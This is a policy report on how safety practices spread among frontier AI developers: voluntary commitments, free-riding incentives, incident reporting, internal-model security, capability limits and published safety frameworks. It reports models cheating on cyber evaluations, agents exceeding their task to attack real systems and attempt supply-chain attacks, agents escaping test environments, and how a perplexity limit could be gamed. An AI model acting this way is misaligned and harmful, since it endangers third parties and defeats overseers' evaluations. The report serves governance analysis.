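# How Safety Practices Spread and Last Across Frontier AI Developers

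## What it means to spread and entrench safety practices, and why it needs institutions

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These models can do serious damage if someone misuses them or if they act in ways nobody intended. In response, developers have worked out safety practices, which are repeatable measures for reducing severe risk. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) sorted the practices then in use or under discussion into nine groups. They range from protecting a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run the model) to watching for misuse after release.

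Testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it is one practice on that list, and this section uses it as a running example. The UK government defined dangerous capabilities as an AI system's abilities to cause significant harm through intentional misuse or accident. Testers might check whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or can break into a company's network by itself. The developer then decides what safeguards the model needs, or whether to release it at all.

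If one developer runs these tests well, the public is only partly protected. A rival may release an equally capable model untested, or the careful developer may drop the tests when a competitor pulls ahead. Diffusion is the spread of a practice from developers that use it to those that do not. Entrenchment means making a practice hard to abandon, so that it survives changes in leadership, competition and politics. But a practice that is hard to abandon is also hard to replace with a better one, and the UK government warned that some practices on its list might prove infeasible or undesirable.

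### Announcing, adopting, carrying out well and keeping

The claim that a developer "tests its models before release" can mean four different things. The weakest is that the company has announced the practice. Fifteen companies did this in 2023, when they made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The first commitment was to carry out red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully, for risks including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Apple signed up the following year.

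Adopting the practice means actually running the tests. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far the 16 signatories had acted on their promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

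The scores show that outsiders could not confirm much of what the companies had announced. Wang and colleagues blame this partly on the design of the commitments, since the White House created no mechanism for monitoring them. The companies did not necessarily break about half their promises, because a company that did the work but published nothing about it scored zero, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security. Some signatories also did little model development, so they had few weights to protect.

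A developer can also run real tests and run them badly. Much depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out everything a model can do, for instance by giving it tools or many attempts at a task. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Timing matters as well. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points to press reports of leading companies rushing their dangerous-capability tests or finishing them only after release. (Trout works for an AI insurance company and favors compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, so this is not a neutral observer.)

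A test that cannot change a release decision offers little protection, however carefully a company runs it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, reported in July that xAI's tests had "gaping holes", including no data on whether its models could do AI research. It also found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a deployment decision. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so this assessment rests on public evidence. The index rated OpenAI's testing as the best of the nine, but urged the company to remove its leadership's power to override its internal safety advisory group.

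The last stage is maintaining the practice when it comes under pressure. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place. It also noted that the institute advocates aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that many of its reviewers share its concerns, which is a reason to treat the institute's letter grades with some caution. The institute's advocacy and its reviewers' views matter less for the pause pledges, because readers can compare the companies' own statements over time.

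These four companies kept testing but loosened their promises about what they would do if test results were bad. A developer can therefore appear to keep a practice while giving up much of its value.

### Why good practices do not spread unaided

Some safety work spreads through ordinary competition. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a company that reduces such errors wins business and its rivals have to respond. Trout argues that competition fails to do this for catastrophic risks, because they are rare and uncertain and preventing one brings no obvious short-term commercial advantage. For the same reasons, competition mostly fails to spread testing for dangerous abilities.

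The most visible obstacle is that safety practices take money and time. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the money and staff needed for testing and research, the revenue a company gives up by not building certain products, and above all the time. If the first company to release a new kind of system wins the most customers, talent and data, a company that delays even briefly for testing could lose them to a competitor. A smaller advantage from being first would weaken the pressure to skip tests, and Askell and colleagues concede that there may be no such advantage in AI, since companies that enter a market late often do better by learning from the leader's mistakes.

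Secrecy is another obstacle, because a developer cannot copy a method it has never seen. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods private, and sometimes safety reasons too, since a detailed test of whether a model knows how to make a pathogen is a partial guide to making one. Secrecy also weakens the market incentive for safety. Askell and colleagues note that buyers who cannot judge how risky a system is cannot pay more for a safer one.

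Running the tests also takes people who understand both the models and the hazard being tested. The evidence that such people are scarce is weaker than the evidence on cost. The Future of Life Institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but xAI is only one company, and the finding may reflect its priorities more than the supply of specialists. Trout traces the science of dangerous-capability testing to work published around the start of 2024. Even if the field began somewhat earlier, it is too young to have many experienced practitioners.

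Finally, developers may doubt that the tests work. In 2023 the UK government called the science of AI evaluation "nascent" and thought it unlikely that any fixed set of tests could reliably detect all the identified risks. Three years later, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported that AI systems were evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A reluctant company can cite these doubts as a respectable reason to wait, and it is difficult for outsiders to tell whether the company means it.

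### Free-riding: a worked illustration

Even if a safety test were public, well understood and known to work, developers might still decline to adopt it, because much of the benefit of one company's caution goes to others. Companies can free-ride, which means benefiting from others' caution without taking the same precautions themselves.

In a hypothetical example with four developers, adopting the practice costs a developer 10 and saves each of the four, including the adopter, 8. The saving might come from a lower chance of a disaster that would hurt all of them.

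| Number of other developers that adopt | Result for a developer that adopts | Result for a developer that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 − 10 = −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 − 10 = 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 24 − 10 = 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 32 − 10 = 22 | 24 |

A lone adopter loses 2. If all four adopt, each gains 22. But in every row, a developer is 2 better off by not adopting, because it saves the cost of 10 and gives up only the 8 it would have gained from its own adoption. Each developer, reasoning separately, therefore declines, and all four get nothing instead of 22 each. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes defecting is in its own interest.

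More generally, let *c* be the cost of the practice, *b* the benefit to each developer when one developer adopts it, and *n* the number of developers. The group gains from universal adoption when *nb* is greater than *c*, but an individual developer gains from its own adoption only when *b* is greater than *c*. The problem arises when *c* lies between *b* and *nb*, as 10 lies between 8 and 32 here.

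A penalty greater than *c* − *b*, which is 2 in this case, makes adopting the better choice. With a penalty of 3, a developer that holds out while the other three adopt gets 21 instead of 24, which is less than the 22 it would get by adopting. The penalty could be a fine, a lost contract or a higher insurance premium. If non-adopters have only an even chance of getting caught, a penalty of 3 is worth 1.5 on average, which is too little to deter free-riding, and the penalty would have to exceed 4. Even without a penalty, each developer would adopt out of self-interest if a shared testing service cut the cost from 10 to 7.

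Real developers differ in size and exposure, and the table leaves out the public, which also benefits from fewer disasters. Companies that deal with each other for years can reward cooperation and retaliate against cheating, which they could not do in a single round of choices. But Askell and colleagues caution that very rapid AI progress would make the situation more like a single round.

They also describe how a race can erode safety over time. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals become less likely to win, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. Drug companies also race to market, but without the same collapse in safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability law and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. The basic case for institutions is that a company acting alone cannot change the payoffs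 its rivals face, but a regulator, an insurer or an industry body with real powers can.

### Shared reputation and the motive to police rivals

Even fierce competitors, however, have a reason to care about each other's conduct, because one company's accident can damage the whole industry by frightening customers, lowering share prices or prompting harsh new laws. The American nuclear industry reached this conclusion after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant. It then created a safety body, whose founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

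*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) measured the effect in the US chemical industry by tracking other companies' share prices in the five days after an accident at one firm. Before the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which gas from a Union Carbide plant in India killed thousands of people, an average accident cut the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. After Bhopal, the drop was about 1.1%. It became negligible once the industry had set up Responsible Care, a self-regulation program.

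An earlier study suggests that investors may forgive quickly. *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995) found that the disaster did little damage to other chemical producers' shares, and that later gains completely offset it. This is compatible with Barnett and King's result, which concerns the more ordinary accidents before and after Bhopal. But together the two results leave it uncertain how strong the motive is, and Barnett and King take no position on whether effects of this size drove chemical companies to organize.

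Shared reputation does not remove the free-rider problem, either. Trout points out that a careless developer can push most of the cost of an accident onto its competitors. In the illustration, shared reputation is one reason each company's precautions are worth 8 to every rival. It makes developers want their rivals to take precautions, which gives them a reason to set up a body that can impose the penalty. Until such a body exists, each still does better by holding out. A good reputation is also not the same as safety. Barnett and King note that researchers studying several major self-regulatory programs found no evidence that the programs curbed members' harmful practices, although the industries benefited.

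President Trump appealed to this motive when announcing a voluntary agreement with AI companies in September 2026. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said, adding that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But companies may have a reason to police their competitors and still lack the inspectors and sanctions to do it.

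### A short chronology

- **July 2023:** Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and eight more join in September.
- **October 2023:** The UK government publishes its list of nine groups of practices, days before hosting the first AI Safety Summit.
- **2024:** Companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- **2025:** California passes SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI whose implementation Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, examine.
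- **First half of 2026:** Five developers publish or update fuller safety frameworks as US and EU compliance deadlines approach.
- **September 28, 2026:** News emerges that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, with the US brokerage industry's self-regulator as the model, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.
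- **September 29, 2026:** Six companies sign the White House accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.
- **December 3, 2026:** The White House publishes the accord's first deadlines, including December 31 for hiring outside auditors, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish.

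## Which practices to spread first

Auditors, regulators and developers' safety staff have limited time, so anyone trying to spread safety practices has to choose which ones to start with. A poor choice can do lasting damage, because entrenched practices are hard to replace.

### Six criteria

How much severe risk a practice removes is the most important criterion and also the hardest to apply. AI catastrophes are too rare for anyone to count how many a practice has prevented. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a lack of consensus even about which risks are most pressing. The practical substitute is to trace the ways harm could happen and ask which of them the practice blocks. For instance, training a public chatbot to refuse dangerous requests does not prevent harm from a model stolen before release.

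A practice also has to work, and so far many work only partly. One example is monitoring, which means examining what an AI system does and produces for signs of trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their effectiveness and limits. Tests for dangerous abilities also have problems. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyberattack ability. In October it found that filtering the training data of biological models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

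A weaker institution can spread a practice that burdens developers less, because a smaller penalty is enough to get them to adopt it, as in the free-riding example. Delay usually hurts a frontier developer more than expense does, so developers will resist a practice that holds up a release more than one that needs a few extra staff.

If outsiders cannot check a practice, rivals cannot trust each other to keep it up and no one can punish a company for dropping it. Protection of model weights is hard for outsiders to check, because companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security.

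Some practices, such as securing model weights against theft, are worth much more when rivals adopt them too. Suppose four developers hold equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights to thieves in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If one developer cuts its own chance to 1%, the chance of at least one theft falls only to 28%. If all four do, it falls to 4%. The benefit of one developer acting alone may be even smaller, since thieves can turn to the others. But a developer that keeps its own agents from attacking outside systems prevents that harm whatever its rivals do, so this kind of containment can spread one company at a time.

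Finally, sharing a practice can leak secrets or help attackers. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so a developer that shares them may speed up its competitors. The danger depends on the practice and how much detail the developer gives. A company can safely publish how it assesses risks, screens employees or divides duties so that nobody can release a model alone. Detailed tests for dangerous abilities and the design of security systems are better shared within a closed industry group or directly between two companies. Cybersecurity firms already publish general advice and keep the details of implementation within smaller circles.

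A rough formula shows how the criteria combine. Let *R* be the share of severe risk that a practice addresses, *e* the fraction of that risk it removes when done well, and *a* the share of developers that carry it out. The benefit is then about *R* × *e* × *a*. Suppose an ambitious practice addresses 40% of the risk and removes half of that, but only a tenth of developers carry it out. It removes 2% of the total. A modest practice that addresses 10% of the risk, also removes half of it and reaches 80% of developers removes 4%. So a practice that addresses a large share of the risk can still be a bad place to start if few developers carry it out. Cost, ease of checking and the danger of leaks mostly affect *a*. The formula overstates the benefit of practices like theft protection, where partial adoption removes less than a proportional share of the risk.

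### The lists that already exist

Experts already agreed on many safety practices by 2023. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of specialists at AI companies, universities and civil society groups, 51 of whom replied out of 92 invited. On average, respondents agreed with each of 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. Five practices each had 98% support: assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, having third parties audit models, restricting how people may use a model, and red-teaming.

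These results do not help much with setting priorities. Respondents could endorse as many practices as they liked, and they endorsed nearly all of them. More than 40% of the people invited did not respond, and those who did may have been more supportive of safety measures than those who did not. The top five practices also reflect the concerns of the time, since most of them take effect around a model's release.

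By late 2026 attention had moved to risks that arise during AI development. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026, set out the technical practices that the institute considers most urgently needed. The institute wrote that AI progress had outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself." It drew on three years of testing frontier models and on work with companies and with its US counterpart. It wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and is not asking for mandatory requirements.

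That US counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote its own list the same month with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents with little human supervision. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for the most advanced AI. The agencies adapted existing cybersecurity guidance and arranged the practices by the stages of an incident: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. One practice is for developers to strengthen their containment before letting agents resume work after an incident.

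The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held an inquiry with witnesses and written evidence, and its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in how the UK governs AI. The missing measures include independent verification of safety claims, controls on internal deployment and training, evidence of safety before release, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity. Several of the gaps need government action, so developers could not fill them by copying one another.

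Misuse gets separate treatment in GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, which Duan, Kara and colleagues published in August 2026. They map five safeguards in current use:

- filtering dangerous material out of the training data
- training a model to behave safely after that first stage
- monitoring how people use it
- controlling who has access
- testing it before deployment

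Duan, Kara and colleagues also set out the evidence for each safeguard and its limitations. They study chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber misuse by people outside governments, so the absence of incident reporting from the map is not evidence against reporting incidents.

The US agencies and the parliamentary committee both list incident reporting and containment. This is some evidence that these two practices belong near the top, but not very strong evidence, because the agencies and the committee were reacting to the same few months of incidents, in which AI agents got out of test environments and acted against real systems.

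### Starting with models used inside the company

A developer's most dangerous model is often one that the public cannot use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that frontier companies use new models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. Practices that take effect only at release don't protect against risks from this earlier internal use.

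Some internal models are also more dangerous by design. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, describes several types:

- "Helpful-only" models, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Staff use them in safety tests and research.
- "Model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave, for instance by cheating on tasks or pretending to share their developers' aims.
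- Models with extra training in a hazardous subject, which show how much damage a bad actor could do by modifying the released version.
- Models that help build or monitor other models, and may therefore have access to the company's training systems.

A thief who stole one of these unreleased models would get abilities that no paying customer has. A model with broad access could also do harm by itself, as a disloyal employee might. Yet some of these models may never undergo full safety testing, because their developer does not intend to release them.

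The essay estimates that leading developers' security is roughly at level 3 of a five-level scale from the research organization RAND. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, but it is not meant to stop the most capable state hackers. A developer could expect to resist those hackers' standard operations only at level 4. The essay acknowledges that Anthropic had already put at least one level 4 measure in place. But it also supports its estimate with an April 2026 incident in which an unauthorized group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

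Its main proposal is "differential security", which means stronger protection for internal models that pose more risk than the company's best public one. The developer would first list every model in internal use, including variants of released models. An automated process would then pick out those that need thorough testing, based on what each model can do, which systems it can access and what would happen if someone stole it. The riskiest would get protection at about level 4. OpenAI's safety framework accepts part of this principle, because it requires extra safeguards during development for models that reach, or seem likely to reach, its "Critical" threshold. However, a model could be more dangerous than any the company sells and still fall short of that threshold.

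Maheshwari and colleagues focus on risk reports, which they want a developer to write whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Each report would argue why that use is safe. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require reports on internal use, and Maheshwari and colleagues designed a single format to satisfy all three, so that developers can write one report instead of three. To guard against leaks, developers would send the most sensitive indicators, on whether a model could act as an insider threat, to regulators in confidence.

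Listing models and reporting on them take little effort, and an auditor with access to company systems can check whether the list is complete. Level 4 security, by contrast, would change how staff work every day, and the essay advises companies to survey their employees before designing it. The essay also argues that some of the necessary technology still needs research and development. The case is therefore stronger for spreading the inventory and the reports right away than for requiring level 4 security of every company by a fixed date.

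The essay and the reporting guide come from overlapping groups of researchers, and both base their arguments on how harm could happen, not on evidence that reports have prevented it. But other groups have reached similar conclusions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants the federal government to have regular, confidential information on models in internal use and on how far AI research is becoming automated (ARI, 2026).

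### Incident reporting

An incident report reduces severe risk only if someone learns from it, so its value depends on whether organizations can learn about their own systems from another's failure. A case from 2026 suggests that they can. In August, AISI disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their task during a cyber evaluation and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), tightened internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. It published the details hoping to help others who do similar work.

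The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Because models from two competing developers had shown the same dangerous behavior, a report about one developer's model was relevant to users of the other's. This is a single case, and it does not show how many developers changed anything after reading about it.

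Reporting incidents requires no scientific breakthrough, but detecting them might. A developer can't report what its monitoring misses, and monitoring is one of the less mature practices. A developer that reports no incidents may be running its models safely, or it may not be looking for incidents. For the same reason, a rise in reports could mean that detection is improving.

Reporting an incident takes little paperwork, but companies fear the lawsuits, bad press and regulatory attention that an honest report can attract. An authority can make companies more willing to report by accepting some reports in confidence and punishing concealed incidents much more heavily than reported ones.

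Outsiders have trouble telling when a company has failed to file a report, but there are some ways to find out. If an agent attacks someone else's computers, the victim may notice. Auditors can compare a company's logs with its reports, and employees can speak up. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, found whistleblower protections in most of the frameworks it examined, but not in New York's RAISE Act. The omission matters because RAISE also sets a strict 72-hour reporting deadline, and employees are among the few people who would know if a company missed it.

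How much a developer gains from incident reporting depends heavily on whether its rivals report too. If four developers each have three instructive incidents a year, one that reports alone shares three lessons and receives none. If all four report, each receives nine. But a company that stays silent while the other three report also receives nine, and it avoids the embarrassment of disclosing its own incidents, so the incentive to free-ride is strong. Voluntary reporting is therefore likely to stay patchy, which is an argument for requiring it.

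A full account of an unfixed security hole can help attackers exploit it, but developers can manage this danger. NIST, NSA and CISA list three separate reporting practices: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. A developer can give each audience a different amount of detail and hold back the riskiest parts until it has fixed the problem.

Above all, the field lacks agreement on what to report and when. CSIS found reporting requirements in many frameworks, but California's SB 53 and the EU code set deadlines according to an incident's severity, while RAISE does not. The US agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, without being told to by the operator or an attacker. Others could adopt this definition, but it does not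 cover the theft of a model's weights or someone tricking a model into helping with a crime, so a complete system would need to define those separately.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Other proposals address the pace of AI development. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would move over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

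A limit needs a yardstick, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. This is a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the words that did come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

For a passage of four words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. The model was about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. (Real models predict fragments of words, called tokens, but the calculation is the same.)

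Perplexity has some advantages as a yardstick because it is a single number, developers already track it, and it falls gradually as models improve. A test made up of questions, by contrast, becomes useless once models can answer nearly all of them. But perplexity does not measure how far a model exceeds people at research, hacking or persuasion. Someone would have to establish how perplexity relates to these abilities before a limit on it could serve as a limit on them.

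Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can make the model much better at them without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company at its perplexity limit could use it to keep building more capable systems.

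Companies normally want their models to look good on tests, but under a limit they would want them to look worse, and they could game the tests to do it. Suppose a developer made the model with a perplexity of 4 give half of its probability to its real prediction and spread the other half evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 words. The probability of each correct word would fall by almost exactly half, and the perplexity would rise to about 8. The model would still rank every word in the same order and lose none of its abilities. An inspector with full access could catch a trick this crude, but a developer could also score its model on unusually difficult text, or weaken it slightly in ways that are harder to spot.

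The proposal has the largest potential benefit of any practice considered here, because it would slow developers down before their systems outran human supervision. It does much worse on the other criteria. There is no agreed limit and no agreed standard for adequate safeguards. A developer that reached the limit could lose an enormous amount. Outsiders would need access to the model and to a common set of test passages to check the results, but the record OpenAI published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) measures how well its models predict the company's own code. Leaks are a smaller problem, though competitors can see from the figures how fast a company is improving.

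The most serious weakness of a joint limit is its dependence on rivals. If one leading developer stayed out, the others would lose ground to it and the danger would continue. Leading developers have loosened their individual pledges to pause, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. A joint limit is meant to remove that competitive pressure, but it would require more trust than those companies have shown so far. Rivals that agree to hold back their products may also face challenges under competition law.

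Negotiators also have little time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the independent evaluator METR calculated from OpenAI's data that loss (the logarithm of perplexity) had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Negotiators could choose a limit that seems comfortably distant, and models could reach it before anyone has agreed on the safeguards.

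Developers could still begin with the measurement by agreeing on shared test passages, having an outside body run the tests, and reporting other measures of ability alongside perplexity. This would cost little, and it would show whether any combination of measures is hard enough to game that a limit could be based on it.

### A low floor for everyone or demanding rules for the leaders

ARI would apply its proposed federal rules only to a handful of well-resourced developers, where it thinks the most serious risks are concentrated. CSIS found that many US bills similarly apply only above a high training threshold. Cost is a good reason to limit rules this way. In a study of how the US could strengthen AI developers' security, RAND doubted that self-regulation is adequate but warned that overly strict requirements could shut out small firms.

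If a rule covers only the leading companies, others will soon have models with the dangerous abilities that prompted it. In July 2026 AISI compared leading models on cyber tasks and found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

For incident reporting, the low threshold is better. Small companies can manage it, and serious incidents do not happen only at the largest developers. One happened at AISI, a government testing body. The US agencies address their guidance to anyone who trains or evaluates highly capable agents, and think it may also suit companies that deploy them.

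Security against state hackers should start with the leading developers, because they hold the models most worth stealing and can afford the protection. The requirement could then extend to other developers as their models reach the same level of ability. This approach depends on tests that measure ability reliably.

### Early standards or better science

Some experts doubt that anyone can write good standards yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds no stable scientific consensus and warns that new AI safety practices often fit badly with established risk management methods or may even undermine them. In *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*, Hersey (2025) reported that AISI's then-director did not expect mature standards for current applications while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology.

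The strongest reason to wait is that an early standard can lock in a mistake. Evaluators usually cap how much computing power an AI agent may use during a test. In 2026 AISI showed that raising the cap changes how capable the agent appears and how difficult a task it can solve. If a standard written two years earlier had fixed the cap, companies could have complied fully and still reported misleading results.

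But waiting does not guarantee a better moment, because what needs to be measured keeps changing. AISI has found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own doubles every few months, and that the doubling is getting faster. Some knowledge could even be lost, because according to AISI, some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

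The disagreement matters less for some practices than for others. Developers can be required now to know which models their staff are using and to tell an authority when an agent breaks out of its test environment, because neither rule depends on a mature science of evaluation. Test methods should remain in guidance that experts can revise easily, since the technology changes so fast. NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to keep changing how companies carry out the practices the agencies list. Early reporting also helps researchers, who need records of real failures to find out which safeguards work.

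### The order the evidence supports

1. **Incident reporting**, with common definitions and deadlines, for everyone who trains or tests highly capable agents. It is cheap, needs little new science and becomes more useful as more organizations join.
2. **Inventories of internal models and risk reports on them**, starting with the leading developers. These cover the period when a company's most capable model gets the least outside scrutiny.
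3. **Stronger containment and security for the riskiest internal models.** This probably removes more risk than either kind of reporting, but it costs far more and some of the technology is not ready.
4. **Better testing and misuse safeguards around release.** Most leading developers already do some of this, so the work now is to improve its quality and bring in those that lag behind.
5. **Shared measurement of how capable models are**, as groundwork for a possible limit. An agreement on the limit itself should wait until the measures are harder to game.

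The evidence most strongly supports putting the two kinds of reporting ahead of a capability limit, because the limit does worse on every criterion except the size of the risk it addresses. The order of the first two could almost as easily be reversed. Third place is the least certain. If thieves or a model's own actions are likely to cause a catastrophe within a year or two, security should come first despite its cost, but no one has a reliable estimate of that likelihood.

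## Published safety frameworks and imitation between companies

A practice can spread without anyone enforcing it if one developer publishes what it does and others copy it. The best-documented case is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will assess and manage severe risks from its models. Most frameworks rely on if-then rules. The developer describes a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards if tests show a model has reached it.

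### From one framework to twelve

METR proposed the idea of a published safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. That autumn, the UK government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and offered its list of nine groups of practices as a guide to what they might contain.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. The full text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The companies promised to publish a framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. They would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable and explain how they would stay below them. If they could not stay below a threshold, they would in the extreme case not develop or deploy the model at all. They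 could change their approach later as long as they published their reasons. Four more companies, including NVIDIA, signed afterwards, bringing the total to twenty.

By March 2025, a month after the French summit, twelve of the twenty companies had published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted twelve that December. Of the other eight, IBM had summarized its existing AI governance and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six had published nothing similar: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

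A partial check in July 2026 found no additional companies with safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found frameworks at five of the nine companies it graded, and METR had already counted all five. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had none, two years after promising one. Existing frameworks have changed much faster than new ones have appeared. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026.

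### How publication leads to copying

The timing suggests that the summit deadline was a major reason companies published their frameworks. Companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Since all twelve existed by March, at least seven must have appeared in the first three months, around the French summit in February. No other signatory published one in the rest of 2025, when there was no new deadline to meet.

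Templates make copying easier. The British list from 2023 was an early template. After the Seoul summit, Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson wrote *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks* for the UK's AISI. It summarized thinking at the time on how to write a framework and divided the job into identifying and assessing risks, reducing them, and governance. METR offers example drafts, including one for companies that have not yet reached the frontier, and will advise developers that ask. In November 2025, METR (2025) also linked draft wording to individual requirements in the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53.

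A template can make a safety framework easy enough for every developer to write, but it does little to reduce the cost of the testing and security that developers commit to in the framework.

Public comparison also gives companies a motive to adopt safety measures. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that once one company commits to a measure, others find it harder to dismiss it as impractical. They also cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories that have not published a framework, but Mistral and Zhipu still have not done so.

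People probably carry ideas between companies too. Researchers change employers, and outside advisers may work with several developers. For instance, SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework. But companies rarely say in their frameworks where the ideas came from, so there is little direct evidence of how much staff movement contributes.

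Companies could have produced similar frameworks without imitating each other, by following the Seoul text, which called for thresholds, safeguards and a point at which to stop.

### What the twelve frameworks have in common

METR found nine elements in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then checked how many of the twelve companies included each. The comparison therefore measures how closely other companies' frameworks resemble those of the leaders, not whether the frameworks are adequate.

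| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Companies without it in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
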